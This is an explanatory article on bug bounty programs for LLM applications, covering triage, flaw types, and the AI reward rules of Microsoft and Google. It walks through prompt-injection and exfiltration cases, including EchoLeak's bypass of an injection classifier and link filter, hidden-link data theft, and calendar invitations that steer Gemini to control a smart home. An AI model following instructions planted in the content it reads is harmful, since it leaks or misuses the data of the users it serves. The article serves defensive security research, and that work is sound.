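# Bug bounty programs for LLM applications: scope, triage and the tools used to find reportable flaws

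## What a bug bounty is and how LLM applications fail

A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws in an organization's products, under published rules. A vulnerability disclosure program also accepts reports under published rules but doesn't pay for them. Some companies now extend these programs to LLM applications, which pass user input and other data to a large language model (LLM) and then show its output or act on it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 vendors of AI products and found that 36% had no established disclosure policy; where rules exist, they differ widely.

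People who run or report to a bug bounty program for an LLM application need to know which flaws are eligible for a reward, how the program judges a report, and what testing tools can add to a report. The answers depend on how a report moves through the program and how LLM applications fail.

### The life of a report

A researcher has a customer account at a hypothetical online shop that runs a bounty program. She notices that the web address of her order page ends in the order number, and wonders whether the server checks who is requesting the page.

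The researcher first reads the program's rules, which set the scope: the products and kinds of flaw that the program accepts or rewards. The rules usually forbid some testing methods. Many also contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that hosts bounty programs for others, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. A company that adopts it treats good-faith research as authorized and waives some restrictive terms of service. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a shop that rents its model from an AI developer cannot give permission on the developer's behalf.

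To test her idea, the researcher opens two accounts, places a cheap order from each, logs in to the first and requests the second account's order page. If the page appears, she has shown the flaw without accessing a stranger's data, and she stops there. Trying thousands of order numbers to see how many customers the flaw affects would be a data breach.

Her report needs a proof of concept, which is steps or code that let the vendor reproduce the flaw without doing harm. *Submission Overview*, from Bugcrowd, another hosting platform, lists the other parts of a report, including the possible security impact and a priority from P1 (most critical) to P5.

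The vendor writes the rules, fixes the product and pays the bounties. The platform receives the reports, and on many programs its staff also do the first triage, which means checking each report for scope, validity, duplication and severity and sending it to the right team. In Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), the analyst checks scope, then looks for duplicates, then replicates the steps. Triage is still largely manual, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programs reject reports, and a working proof of concept counts for more than a convincing write-up.

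HackerOne's *Report States* names the states a report can enter next. A report that the analyst cannot reproduce goes to "Needs More Info" and closes automatically after 30 days without an answer. A confirmed report becomes "Triaged", and the vendor's developers start on a fix, in this case a check that the account owns the order. The researcher then tests again, and if the flaw is gone, the report closes as "Resolved", which adds seven points to her reputation score on the platform. A report can also close as "Informative", meaning it is accurate but needs no action, or as "Not Applicable", which deducts five points.

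The reward usually depends on the flaw's severity, a grade based on its consequences and how easy it is to exploit. Some programs pay when they accept a report, others after the flaw is fixed. Publication comes last, normally with the vendor's agreement. A flaw in software that customers install themselves often also gets a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, so that users know to update.

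Each of these steps takes time and can lead to disputes. Bugcrowd encourages vendors to settle a report's final status within 14 days of triage, and tells researchers how to follow up if they don't. Huntr, a platform for flaws in open-source software that Palo Alto Networks bought in July 2025, stopped taking new reports on open-source projects on June 30, 2026, according to its Huntr 2.0 FAQ, though its program for flaws in model file formats stayed open. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* attributes the change to triage delays, duplicate reports and disputes over severity scores. The company now runs contests in which researchers attack sandboxed AI agents, software detects successful attacks, and leaderboard rank determines the prize. This works because huntr owns the target and defines success in advance, both of which are harder for a shop with real customers.

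### One request through the shop assistant

Suppose the shop now adds an assistant that reads orders and product reviews, sends email and issues refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, requests a refund and asks whether the steel model is better.

| Stage | What happens | Whose text enters |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Sends the message and the login cookie | The customer's |
| Web server | Identifies the account and assembles the model's input | None |
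| System prompt | The server adds the operator's hidden instructions, such as the refund policy | The shop's |
| Retrieved text | The server adds the customer's order and the reviews of the steel kettle | The shop's, and that of strangers who wrote reviews |
| Model | Processes all of this as one sequence and generates a continuation | None |
| Tool call | The output names a function and its inputs, such as a refund for this order; the server runs it and returns the result to the model | Whatever the tool returns, which may include outsiders' text |
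| Reply | The model writes an answer and the browser displays it | None, though parts may echo a review |

A tool call is thus model output that ordinary software carries out. An LLM application that can act this way is an agent. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a loop in its taxonomy of attacks on AI in which the software prompts a model, uses the output to select and call a function, and puts the result into the next prompt.

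The reviews matter most for security. They come from third parties, and anyone with an account can write one, yet the model receives them in the same sequence as the shop's instructions. NIST traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

### Five kinds of finding

Researchers disagree on whether flaws in AI systems are a new kind of flaw. Piao and colleagues describe how some see them as special because they exploit rules that a model learned from data, while others see a leak as the same problem whatever mechanism causes it. For a bounty program, it is more practical to ask who a flaw harms and whether anyone can fix it.

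**An ordinary web flaw around the model.** The flaw that opens an order page to the wrong account would exist even if the shop had no assistant. It harms other customers, and one ownership check on the server fixes it. Some web flaws involve the model's output. If the shop's page inserts replies as raw HTML, a script in a reply will run in the customer's browser. Encoding the text before display prevents this, whatever the model writes.

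**Direct prompt injection.** The user types instructions that make the model disregard its operator's instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's assistant to recite its system prompt or refund an order that falls outside the returns policy. Reciting the prompt harms only the shop, and only if the prompt contained something worth hiding. NIST notes that companies may regard prompts as commercial secrets, and that for some models a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts. An improper refund costs the shop money, but the refund function can prevent it by checking the returns policy in ordinary code, even though users can still persuade the model to attempt the refund.

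In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a review of a steel kettle. The customer who asks about kettles never sees the attack and is often its victim. In the worst case, the assistant emails her order history to the attacker. This is called data exfiltration, which means moving data to a place where the attacker can read it.

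Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured who bears this sort of harm in a simulated shop. The attacker controlled only reviews, ratings and product information, as a real reviewer or seller could. The researchers tested two browsing agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. These agents worked for the customer through a browser and used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular shop's assistant. The pattern of harm is more useful. Attacks on the customer succeeded about half the time but disrupted the customer's own task in fewer than one run in five. Customers who get what they asked for have no reason to complain, so a vendor that waits for complaints will miss most of these cases.

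Prompt injection has no complete fix. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, by writing queries that treat the input only as data. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that LLMs may never have an equivalent defence, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. The problem was still unsolved in June 2026, when *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported on a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel. Fogel cited the developer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that the danger is greatest when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The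 shop assistant has all three through its access to orders, reviews and email.

The shop can still limit the damage. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a principle that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion. A stranger who writes a review cannot send email from the shop, so the assistant should not be able to either while it reads the review.

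A **jailbreak** is input that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Usage varies, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of LLM security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. For a bounty, the difference that matters is that a direct injection overrides the shop's instructions, while a jailbreak gets past the developer's refusals. A customer who talks the shop assistant into explaining how to make a weapon has gained nothing from the shop and harmed no other customer. Any victims are people whom someone later uses the answer to harm. The shop can filter some requests, but OWASP considers continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms necessary for effective prevention. That work falls mainly to the developer and has no obvious end.

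**A wrong or offensive answer** can occur without an attack. For example, the assistant tells a customer that the steel kettle can go in the dishwasher when it can't. The customer ruins the kettle, and the shop may have to replace it. Correcting the product page may fix that answer, but no patch stops a model from making mistakes in general. The same answer would be a security finding if a competitor had planted it through a review, so a triager needs to know what caused the answer as well as what it said.

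### Attacks that work some of the time, and fixes that block one wording

The faulty order page opens on every request until the shop fixes it, after which it never opens again. Flaws that involve a model rarely reproduce so reliably, and a fix rarely removes them so completely.

The first problem is that identical input can lead to different actions, because a model usually picks each token at random from a weighted set of candidates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate across five malicious tasks was 57% after one attempt at each and 80% after 25. More recent models are also inconsistent. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a public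 contest against 13 models and reran 2,679 of the winning attacks. Many did not work reliably even on the model they had originally succeeded against.

Flaws that work only some of the time are hard to triage. Suppose a planted review takes effect in 30% of conversations. An analyst who tries it three times has about one chance in three of seeing nothing (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and may close the report under a heading such as "Not Reproducible", one of the grounds for rejection in Bugcrowd's *Understanding Substates*. When the analyst retests after a fix, it takes nine failures in a row before the chance of an unrepaired flaw producing that result drops below 5%. A useful report therefore gives a count, such as 6 successes in 20 tries, and the exact starting point. Wang and colleagues found that one agent followed an injected instruction in 97% of runs when it started at the injected text,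 and in 71% when it had to find its own way from the home page.

A low success rate doesn't make the shop safe either, because the attacker posts the review once and every customer who asks about that kettle triggers another attempt. At a success rate of 1%, a thousand conversations would yield about ten victims.

The second problem is that an attacker can reword a blocked prompt without limit, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases. A shop that blocks the exact sentence in the report has stopped only one attack. Against the Claude model that CAISI tested, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 63 successful entries were close variants of one template. Together they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine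 models.

Whether 63 such entries count as 63 findings or one matters for payment as well as security. HackerOne lets a vendor mark reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all, but requires a new report for any bypass of an earlier fix. Under those definitions, rewording the kettle review may earn a researcher nothing before the fix but may count as a new finding afterward. A vendor can avoid most of this by preventing the attack's consequence. If the server refuses to send the assistant's email to any address except the customer's own, one request is enough to test the fix. No rewording of the review will then get her order history emailed to the attacker, although the review may still affect how the assistant assesses the kettle.

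## Microsoft Copilot: grading prompt injection by its effect on other users

Microsoft offers several assistants under the name Copilot. The consumer version answers questions in a browser, a phone app or a chat service such as WhatsApp. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, also draws on an employee's email and files. A prompt injection against either one might produce a silly answer or send private documents to a stranger. Microsoft separates these cases with a severity classification for AI systems, which its staff call the AI bug bar.

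Microsoft's main test for a prompt injection is whether it harms someone other than the attacker. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), Andrew Paverd, a research manager at the company, said that Microsoft would immediately address an injection that harms other users. If an injection only makes the AI behave a little differently, the company first asks whether it belongs in the bounty program. Google also sorts AI reports by harm, but uses different categories.

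### Zero clicks or one

Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the victim. The rating is Important if the victim has to do something first, such as click a link. Security researchers call these zero-click and one-click attacks. Needing a click gives the victim, or a filter on their employer's network, a chance to stop the attack.

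If the shop from the previous section used these grades, a kettle review that made the assistant email a customer's order history to the attacker would be Critical, because the customer only has to use the assistant normally, by asking about kettles. If the review could only make the assistant show her a link with the order history hidden in its address, the flaw would be Important, because the data would leave when she clicked the link.

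Some injections only change what the assistant writes. A seller might plant a review that makes the assistant recommend a worse kettle to everyone who asks. Microsoft's table lists this effect, influencing or manipulating the output, but as of June 2026 it gave no grade for it, so a researcher cannot tell from the table how Microsoft would rate such a finding. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the bug bar in 2023, puts a manipulated answer out of scope if only the attacker sees it. Severity rises if other users see the answer directly, or if someone uses it to make decisions that affect those users. By that reasoning, the seller's review should count because other users see the recommendation it changes.

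### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the startup Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

The attack began with an email from someone outside the company. When an employee later asked Copilot a work question, it searched her data for relevant text and could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then made the model pick out sensitive material from the other text it had retrieved. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation".

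Microsoft had defenses against each part of the attack. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that it got past a classifier that looks for injection attempts and a filter that removes links from answers. The employee's browser then automatically requested an image, and that request could carry the data out without her clicking anything.

Two boundaries failed. An outsider's text controlled a model acting for the employee, and company data then reached an outside server. The limit on privileges that David C recommends would have blocked the theft, because the email's sender had no right to read the employee's files.

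Microsoft's grade follows the bug bar. Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* (2025) lists the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as Critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The CVE record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that the attacker needs no privileges or user interaction. Microsoft therefore did not count the employee's question to Copilot as interaction.

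Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and both sides published on June 11. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives transparency as the reason for issuing a CVE and records no exploitation by attackers. Less than a year earlier, Paverd had said that the industry was still discussing the use of CVEs for AI flaws.

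Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one-click attack on the same product. Instructions in a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user could not see. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery. The bug bar's guideline severity for such a flaw is Important.

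Microsoft treats these grades as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a flaw that requires one click isn't always rated Important. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search. An attacker could use it to steal emails, calendar entries and files from a victim who clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. According to The Next Web (2026), Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical on its own scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the word "critical" to Varonis and reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, or medium, because it needed a click. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, treating it as needing no user interaction.

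Microsoft's reward tables use its own severity grades, so the difference between 6.5 and 7.5 doesn't directly affect payment. A flaw graded Important usually earns half the reward of one graded Critical.

### Inferred data, system prompts and harmful content

The bug bar also covers attackers who query a model to infer information that its owner keeps private. The severity depends on how confidential that information is.

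| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
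| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Model theft is the only entry that can be rated Critical. It mainly harms the model's owner, so Microsoft does not grade solely by harm to other users. An attack could qualify by building a functionally equivalent copy of a confidential model from its answers alone. If the weights can be downloaded from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats this as an ordinary information disclosure flaw and grades it under its older rules for online services.

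All of these entries require the attacker to reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. This matters because models can output false details. If the shop assistant produced a name and address that looked like a customer's, the researcher would still need to show that they came from a real record. She could do this safely by typing a harmless marker phrase into one test account and trying to extract it from another.

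Microsoft does not treat extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. It did in 2023, when the first version of its bug bar listed prompt extraction as a flaw type and graded it by how confidential the prompt was. The current version gives no reason for the change, but the exclusion fits the rest of the scheme because reading Copilot's instructions does not affect other users. System prompts are also hard to keep secret. A password inside a system prompt would be different, and a researcher who finds one should report it and explain what it might give access to, without trying it.

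Microsoft marks reports of harmful content only as in or out of scope for investigation, without grading their severity. The categories of harmful content include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, election misinformation, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, and unequal treatment of demographic groups. Reviewers consider how detailed the answer is, whether the information is readily available elsewhere, and how the user obtained it. They concentrate on finished services rather than experimental ones.

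A jailbreak that gets Copilot to explain how to make a weapon may therefore lead to an investigation, but it earns no bounty. Researchers can report it through the portal used for security flaws by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact. The security team does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material. Those must go through the product's own reporting feature or a separate Microsoft form.

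### What a report earns

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant and sets rewards by type of flaw and severity. These are the amounts in force in November 2026 for a complete report:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; deserialization of untrusted data (loading data in a way that can run an attacker's code) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
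| Authentication flaws; improper access control; SQL or command injection; server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for the attacker) | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection; inferential information disclosure; cross-site scripting and four other web flaws | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

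Low-severity flaws earn nothing. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the listed amount, so the award for a Critical prompt injection falls from $8,000 to $800. Microsoft advises researchers to include clear steps, proof-of-concept code and a detailed analysis. For Copilot, it also asks for the conversation ID, which helps staff find the exact exchange, since the flaw may not reproduce on the first try.

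The AI-specific flaws are in the lowest-paid row, so the type of flaw can matter more than its severity. Suppose a researcher finds that a web page can make Copilot run her code on a Microsoft server and fetch data from her second test account, without a click from that account. This Critical chain earns up to $8,000 as inference manipulation and up to $30,000 as code injection. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a submission qualifies, so she could receive up to $30,000, not the sum of the two. She has to prove that the code ran, because the program excludes cases in which the model only simulates running it.

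A researcher with a working prompt injection therefore has good reason to check what it can reach behind the model before she reports it, as far as the testing rules allow. The rules prohibit accessing other customers' data and any further activity after a successful break-in, so she should stop once a harmless command shows that her code runs.

The program's exclusions repeat much of the bug bar. Microsoft does not pay for injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, for leaked system prompts or for harmful content. It tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI models to OpenAI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has separate rules and is one of several coding agent vendors that have paid for prompt injection reports.

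The Copilot rules also exclude any pattern of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations", but they don't name the patterns. Since prompt injection has no complete fix, Microsoft could in principle apply this exclusion to many reports, and researchers can't check beforehand whether it covers theirs.

### The rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, for which the current rules are harder to find. Microsoft published a reward table for it with a maximum of $30,000, but the table applied only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only to participants in Zero Day Quest's invitation-only live hacking event. The event paid for Critical and Important flaws, with rewards that depended on the quality of the report. A Critical prompt injection earned $8,000 for a high-quality report, $5,000 for a medium-quality one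 and $2,000 for a low-quality one.

No standing program has replaced it. Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* list from July 2026 has separate entries for Copilot and M365, the online services that include Outlook, Teams and SharePoint. The *M365 Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, does not name Copilot among its products and has no row for inference manipulation.

The fallback appears to be the Standard Award Policy in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*. It covers Microsoft's cloud services in general and pays $5,000 for a complete report of a Critical flaw and $2,500 for an Important one. The flaw must lead to information disclosure, elevation of privilege, remote code execution or spoofing. Data theft like EchoLeak would qualify as information disclosure, which is how Microsoft classified EchoLeak in its advisory.

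On this reading, a new flaw of the same kind would earn $5,000 in the product that reads company email and $12,000 in the consumer assistant. A researcher might get $12,000 for the email flaw too by arguing that it falls under the M365 program, which pays that amount for a Critical information disclosure. That program accepts flaws in supporting resources if they affect a listed service, and stolen email would affect Outlook. It is unclear from the rules whether Copilot counts as a supporting resource, but the researcher doesn't have to pick the right program, because Microsoft checks each submission against all its programs and pays the highest award available.

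The general terms, last updated on November 20, 2026, affect AI reports in other ways too:

- Output from a scanner is not enough. The researcher has to add an analysis that shows the flaw is exploitable.
- If one flaw appears in several products and needs separate fixes, Microsoft pays for at most ten of these variants.
- A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty. The details of an exploit must stay private for 30 days after the fix.
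- A researcher who disagrees with a severity grade or an amount can request one review within 30 days. The result is final.

Assessment typically takes about two weeks, but the deadline rule can make researchers wait much longer to publish; Aim Labs waited about five months.

### From Bing to every online service

Microsoft launched the program on October 12, 2023, for the AI features of its Bing search engine, with rewards of up to $15,000. It moved the program to the Copilot brand in April 2024. That November it raised the rewards and replaced the program's list of eligible flaws with a reference to the AI bug bar. Since then, changes to the bug bar have also changed which flaws the program pays for. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft removed the reward for tampering with a model during training because the bug bar no longer listed it.

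The consumer assistant's bounty program changed most in February 2025. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced rewards of up to $5,000 for Moderate-severity flaws and added the severity rules for online services alongside the AI bug bar. Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram came into scope at the same time.

The change helps AI research less than the headline figure suggests, because only code injection and deserialization reach $5,000 at Moderate severity in the current table. The AI-specific flaws rated Moderate in the bug bar all involve inferring facts about training data, such as whether it contained a particular record, and they pay $1,000. Proving such an inference with enough confidence could take far more work than finding a web flaw that pays the same.

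In December 2025 Microsoft widened its bounty scope well beyond Copilot by making critical flaws in any of its online services eligible by default, even if the faulty code belonged to another company or an open-source project (*Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, 2025). New services are in scope from the day of their release. This suits AI products, which change often and combine parts from many suppliers. The current guidelines also extend the standard award to flaws rated Important.

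By August 2026, the wider scope had led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards that Microsoft would not have paid before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports across all its products in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The average was about $7,900 per report, close to the standard reward for a Critical prompt injection in consumer Copilot.

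## Google: paying for harmful actions and data leaks, and excluding jailbreaks

Google sorts AI flaws by what the attacker achieves. It can pay $20,000 for a prompt injection that makes an assistant tamper with someone else's account, but it pays nothing for a jailbreak that gets the same assistant to write something forbidden.

Google calls its bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs, or VRPs. It opened one for AI on October 6, 2025, after two years of handling AI reports through its abuse VRP. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the new program accepts reports of flaws in which interaction with an LLM or other generative AI system is integral. A flaw that let one customer open another's order page would not count, even if the shop also had an AI assistant.

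### Eight categories and three tiers of product

The table shows the highest base rewards at the program's launch. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the attacks that qualify, TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the codes, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the caps for the less serious categories.

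| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| S1: rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| S2: sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1: phishing enablement | Plants lasting HTML on a Google-branded page that other users see, with no warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
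| A2: model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| A3: context manipulation | Lastingly alters the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| A4: access control bypass | Extracts less sensitive data that should be out of reach | Under $5,000 |
| A5: unauthorized product usage | Turns on server-side features without authorization | Under $5,000 |
| A6: cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else | Under $5,000 |

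The reward also depends on the product's tier. The flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace applications. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a third tier. Reporting a rogue action earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Reporting a leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the third. According to VPNHub, the lowest cash reward is $100, for cross-user denial of service in a standard product.

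Google's example of a rogue action is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Its example of data exfiltration is an injection that summarizes all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports both examples.

The first example closely resembles a real attack from two months earlier. In August 2025, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed that a Google Calendar invitation could carry hidden instructions to Gemini, as Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports. After the victim asked Gemini to summarize her calendar and thanked it for the answer, the instructions made Google's home agent open windows or switch off lights. The researchers had told Google about the attack before they presented it.

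A report on such an attack should identify the product at fault. SecurityWeek's list of flagship products includes the Gemini apps but not Google Home. A researcher who shows that Gemini accepted the instructions from the invitation therefore has a better case for the flagship rate than one who reports only that the windows opened.

Google can raise the base reward for a report's quality and for the novelty of the flaw. Together these multipliers can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000, which implies a maximum factor of 1.5. Suppose a researcher sends an email to a second test account she owns, and it makes Gmail's assistant summarize that account's inbox and forward the summary to her. This is sensitive data exfiltration in a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $15,000. If the same maximum factor applies, an exceptional report could earn $22,500. For a third-tier product, the base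 reward would be up to $10,000 and the maximum $15,000.

Google's reward table has no separate, lower-paying row for prompt injection, unlike Microsoft's table for Copilot. Google pays at most a quarter as much for model theft as for a rogue action, while Microsoft can give model theft its top severity grade.

### Vulnerabilities and abuse risks

The letters S and A in the category codes appear to stand for security and abuse, which Google treats as different problems. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk is often inherent in a feature that works as designed but can be used in an unexpected way to cause damage. Google usually wants to keep such a feature and add protections that prevent people from exploiting it on a large scale.

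One of Google's examples is a social network that lets new users upload their contacts to find friends who already have accounts. Each lookup is useful and harmless on its own, but unless there is a quota on lookups, a spammer can upload millions of addresses and build a database of the network's users.

Google rewards reports of techniques for abuse, but not reports of individual cases. For example, a way to shift a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems miss would qualify, but a report of one restaurant with suspicious ratings would not.

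The shop assistant could have both kinds of problem. If it lets customers email a product recommendation to a friend, a spammer could use it to send thousands of messages from the shop's address. The shop would want to keep the feature and limit the number of messages. If the assistant shows one customer another customer's order, the shop should fix the flaw completely, because that behavior has no legitimate use.

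Indirect prompt injection fits both descriptions. The general problem looks like an abuse risk, because Gemini is supposed to read calendars and operate lights, and no fix stops every injection. But Google can close a particular route, such as one that lets a calendar invitation open a window, as it would any other loophole. Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports within its abuse program. Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the Google managers who announced the change, admitted that researchers had been confused about how the company dealt with AI-related abuse, according to TechRadar.

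A single Google panel now reviews both abuse and security reports. It pays the highest reward available under either table, so a researcher doesn't lose money by choosing the wrong label. AI rewards are also easier to predict, because the new table starts from the category of harm and the product, both of which a researcher can usually identify before submitting. The abuse rules in force in March 2025 set rewards by impact and probability, from credit without payment up to $13,337. To judge probability, the panel considered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and whether the victim was likely to notice.

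### Why jailbreaks earn nothing

Google pays for reports of prompt injections that harm a victim's account or data. It excludes what it calls content-related issues, where the only result is text the model should not have produced. Press accounts seem to conflict on whether prompt injection is covered. SecurityWeek reports that it is excluded, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend), while TechRadar lists it among the covered flaws. Google's examples largely resolve this, because the unlocked door and the stolen email summary both begin with an injection.

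*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's review of the program's first year, explains why the program excludes jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their effect on users hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is difficult to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any given model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, and stopping them all may be impossible.

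Google pays for indirect injections, which an attacker can reword as endlessly as jailbreaks, so the number of possible jailbreaks cannot by itself justify excluding them. The two differ in how they can be fixed. If Google required the owner to confirm on her phone before a door unlocked, that step would block the action however the injection was worded, and Google could treat all the reports it resolves as one flaw. With a jailbreak, the harmful result is the text itself, and the main remedy is continued training of the model. Triagers can rarely say when such training has fixed the flaw in a particular report, and Google wants its program to provide "timely, valuable rewards".

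The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker, because the victims may be people outside it. Google accepts that jailbreaks have real negative effects. They also resemble its definition of an abuse risk, because they turn a useful feature, answering questions, to a damaging purpose. The case for excluding jailbreaks therefore depends mostly on how hard they are to judge and count. A program can reduce that difficulty by paying only for narrowly defined jailbreaks, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

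In its first-year review, Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, partly to learn how to grade their impact and recognize duplicates. Grants would fund the research without requiring Google to price each jailbreak. The 2025 rules still kept jailbreaks out of the bounty program.

These rules are harder to apply to a direct prompt injection that harms the operator. When a customer talks the shop assistant into an improper refund, the attack stays within her own session, but Google's other objections to jailbreaks don't apply. The shop can measure its loss, and reports that the same check in the refund function would fix are duplicates.

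Google's categories include some harms to the operator, such as model theft and unauthorized product usage. A user who got Gemini to switch on a paid feature for her own account would seem to qualify under unauthorized product usage, although it is one of the lowest-paid categories. That ranking may suit Google, for which one stolen subscription is a small loss. A shop whose assistant can issue refunds would need to add a category for improper payments if it copied the ranking. Otherwise, researchers would have little reason to report the flaw most likely to cost the shop money.

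### Reporting a jailbreak and reproducing a flaw

Google asks researchers to report jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems through the feedback function inside each AI product. According to SecurityWeek, these reports should include the model, the context and other metadata. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) gives the same route for content issues. Reports sent this way are not eligible for a bounty, but the product can record details the researcher might not know, such as the exact model version.

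In its first-year review, Google wrote that it sometimes couldn't reproduce an AI flaw even from a clear report with a video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and further tuning can make a flaw disappear and later return. When an attempt to reproduce a flaw fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, an analyst would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

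Researchers who submit a bounty report must verify the flaw themselves and describe an in-scope threat in plain language. According to the abuse rules, they may also target only their own accounts, and a short link to a proof of concept is more useful than a video explaining the consequences. A report of an AI flaw should also include the model, the time and the number of successful attempts.

### Payments since 2023

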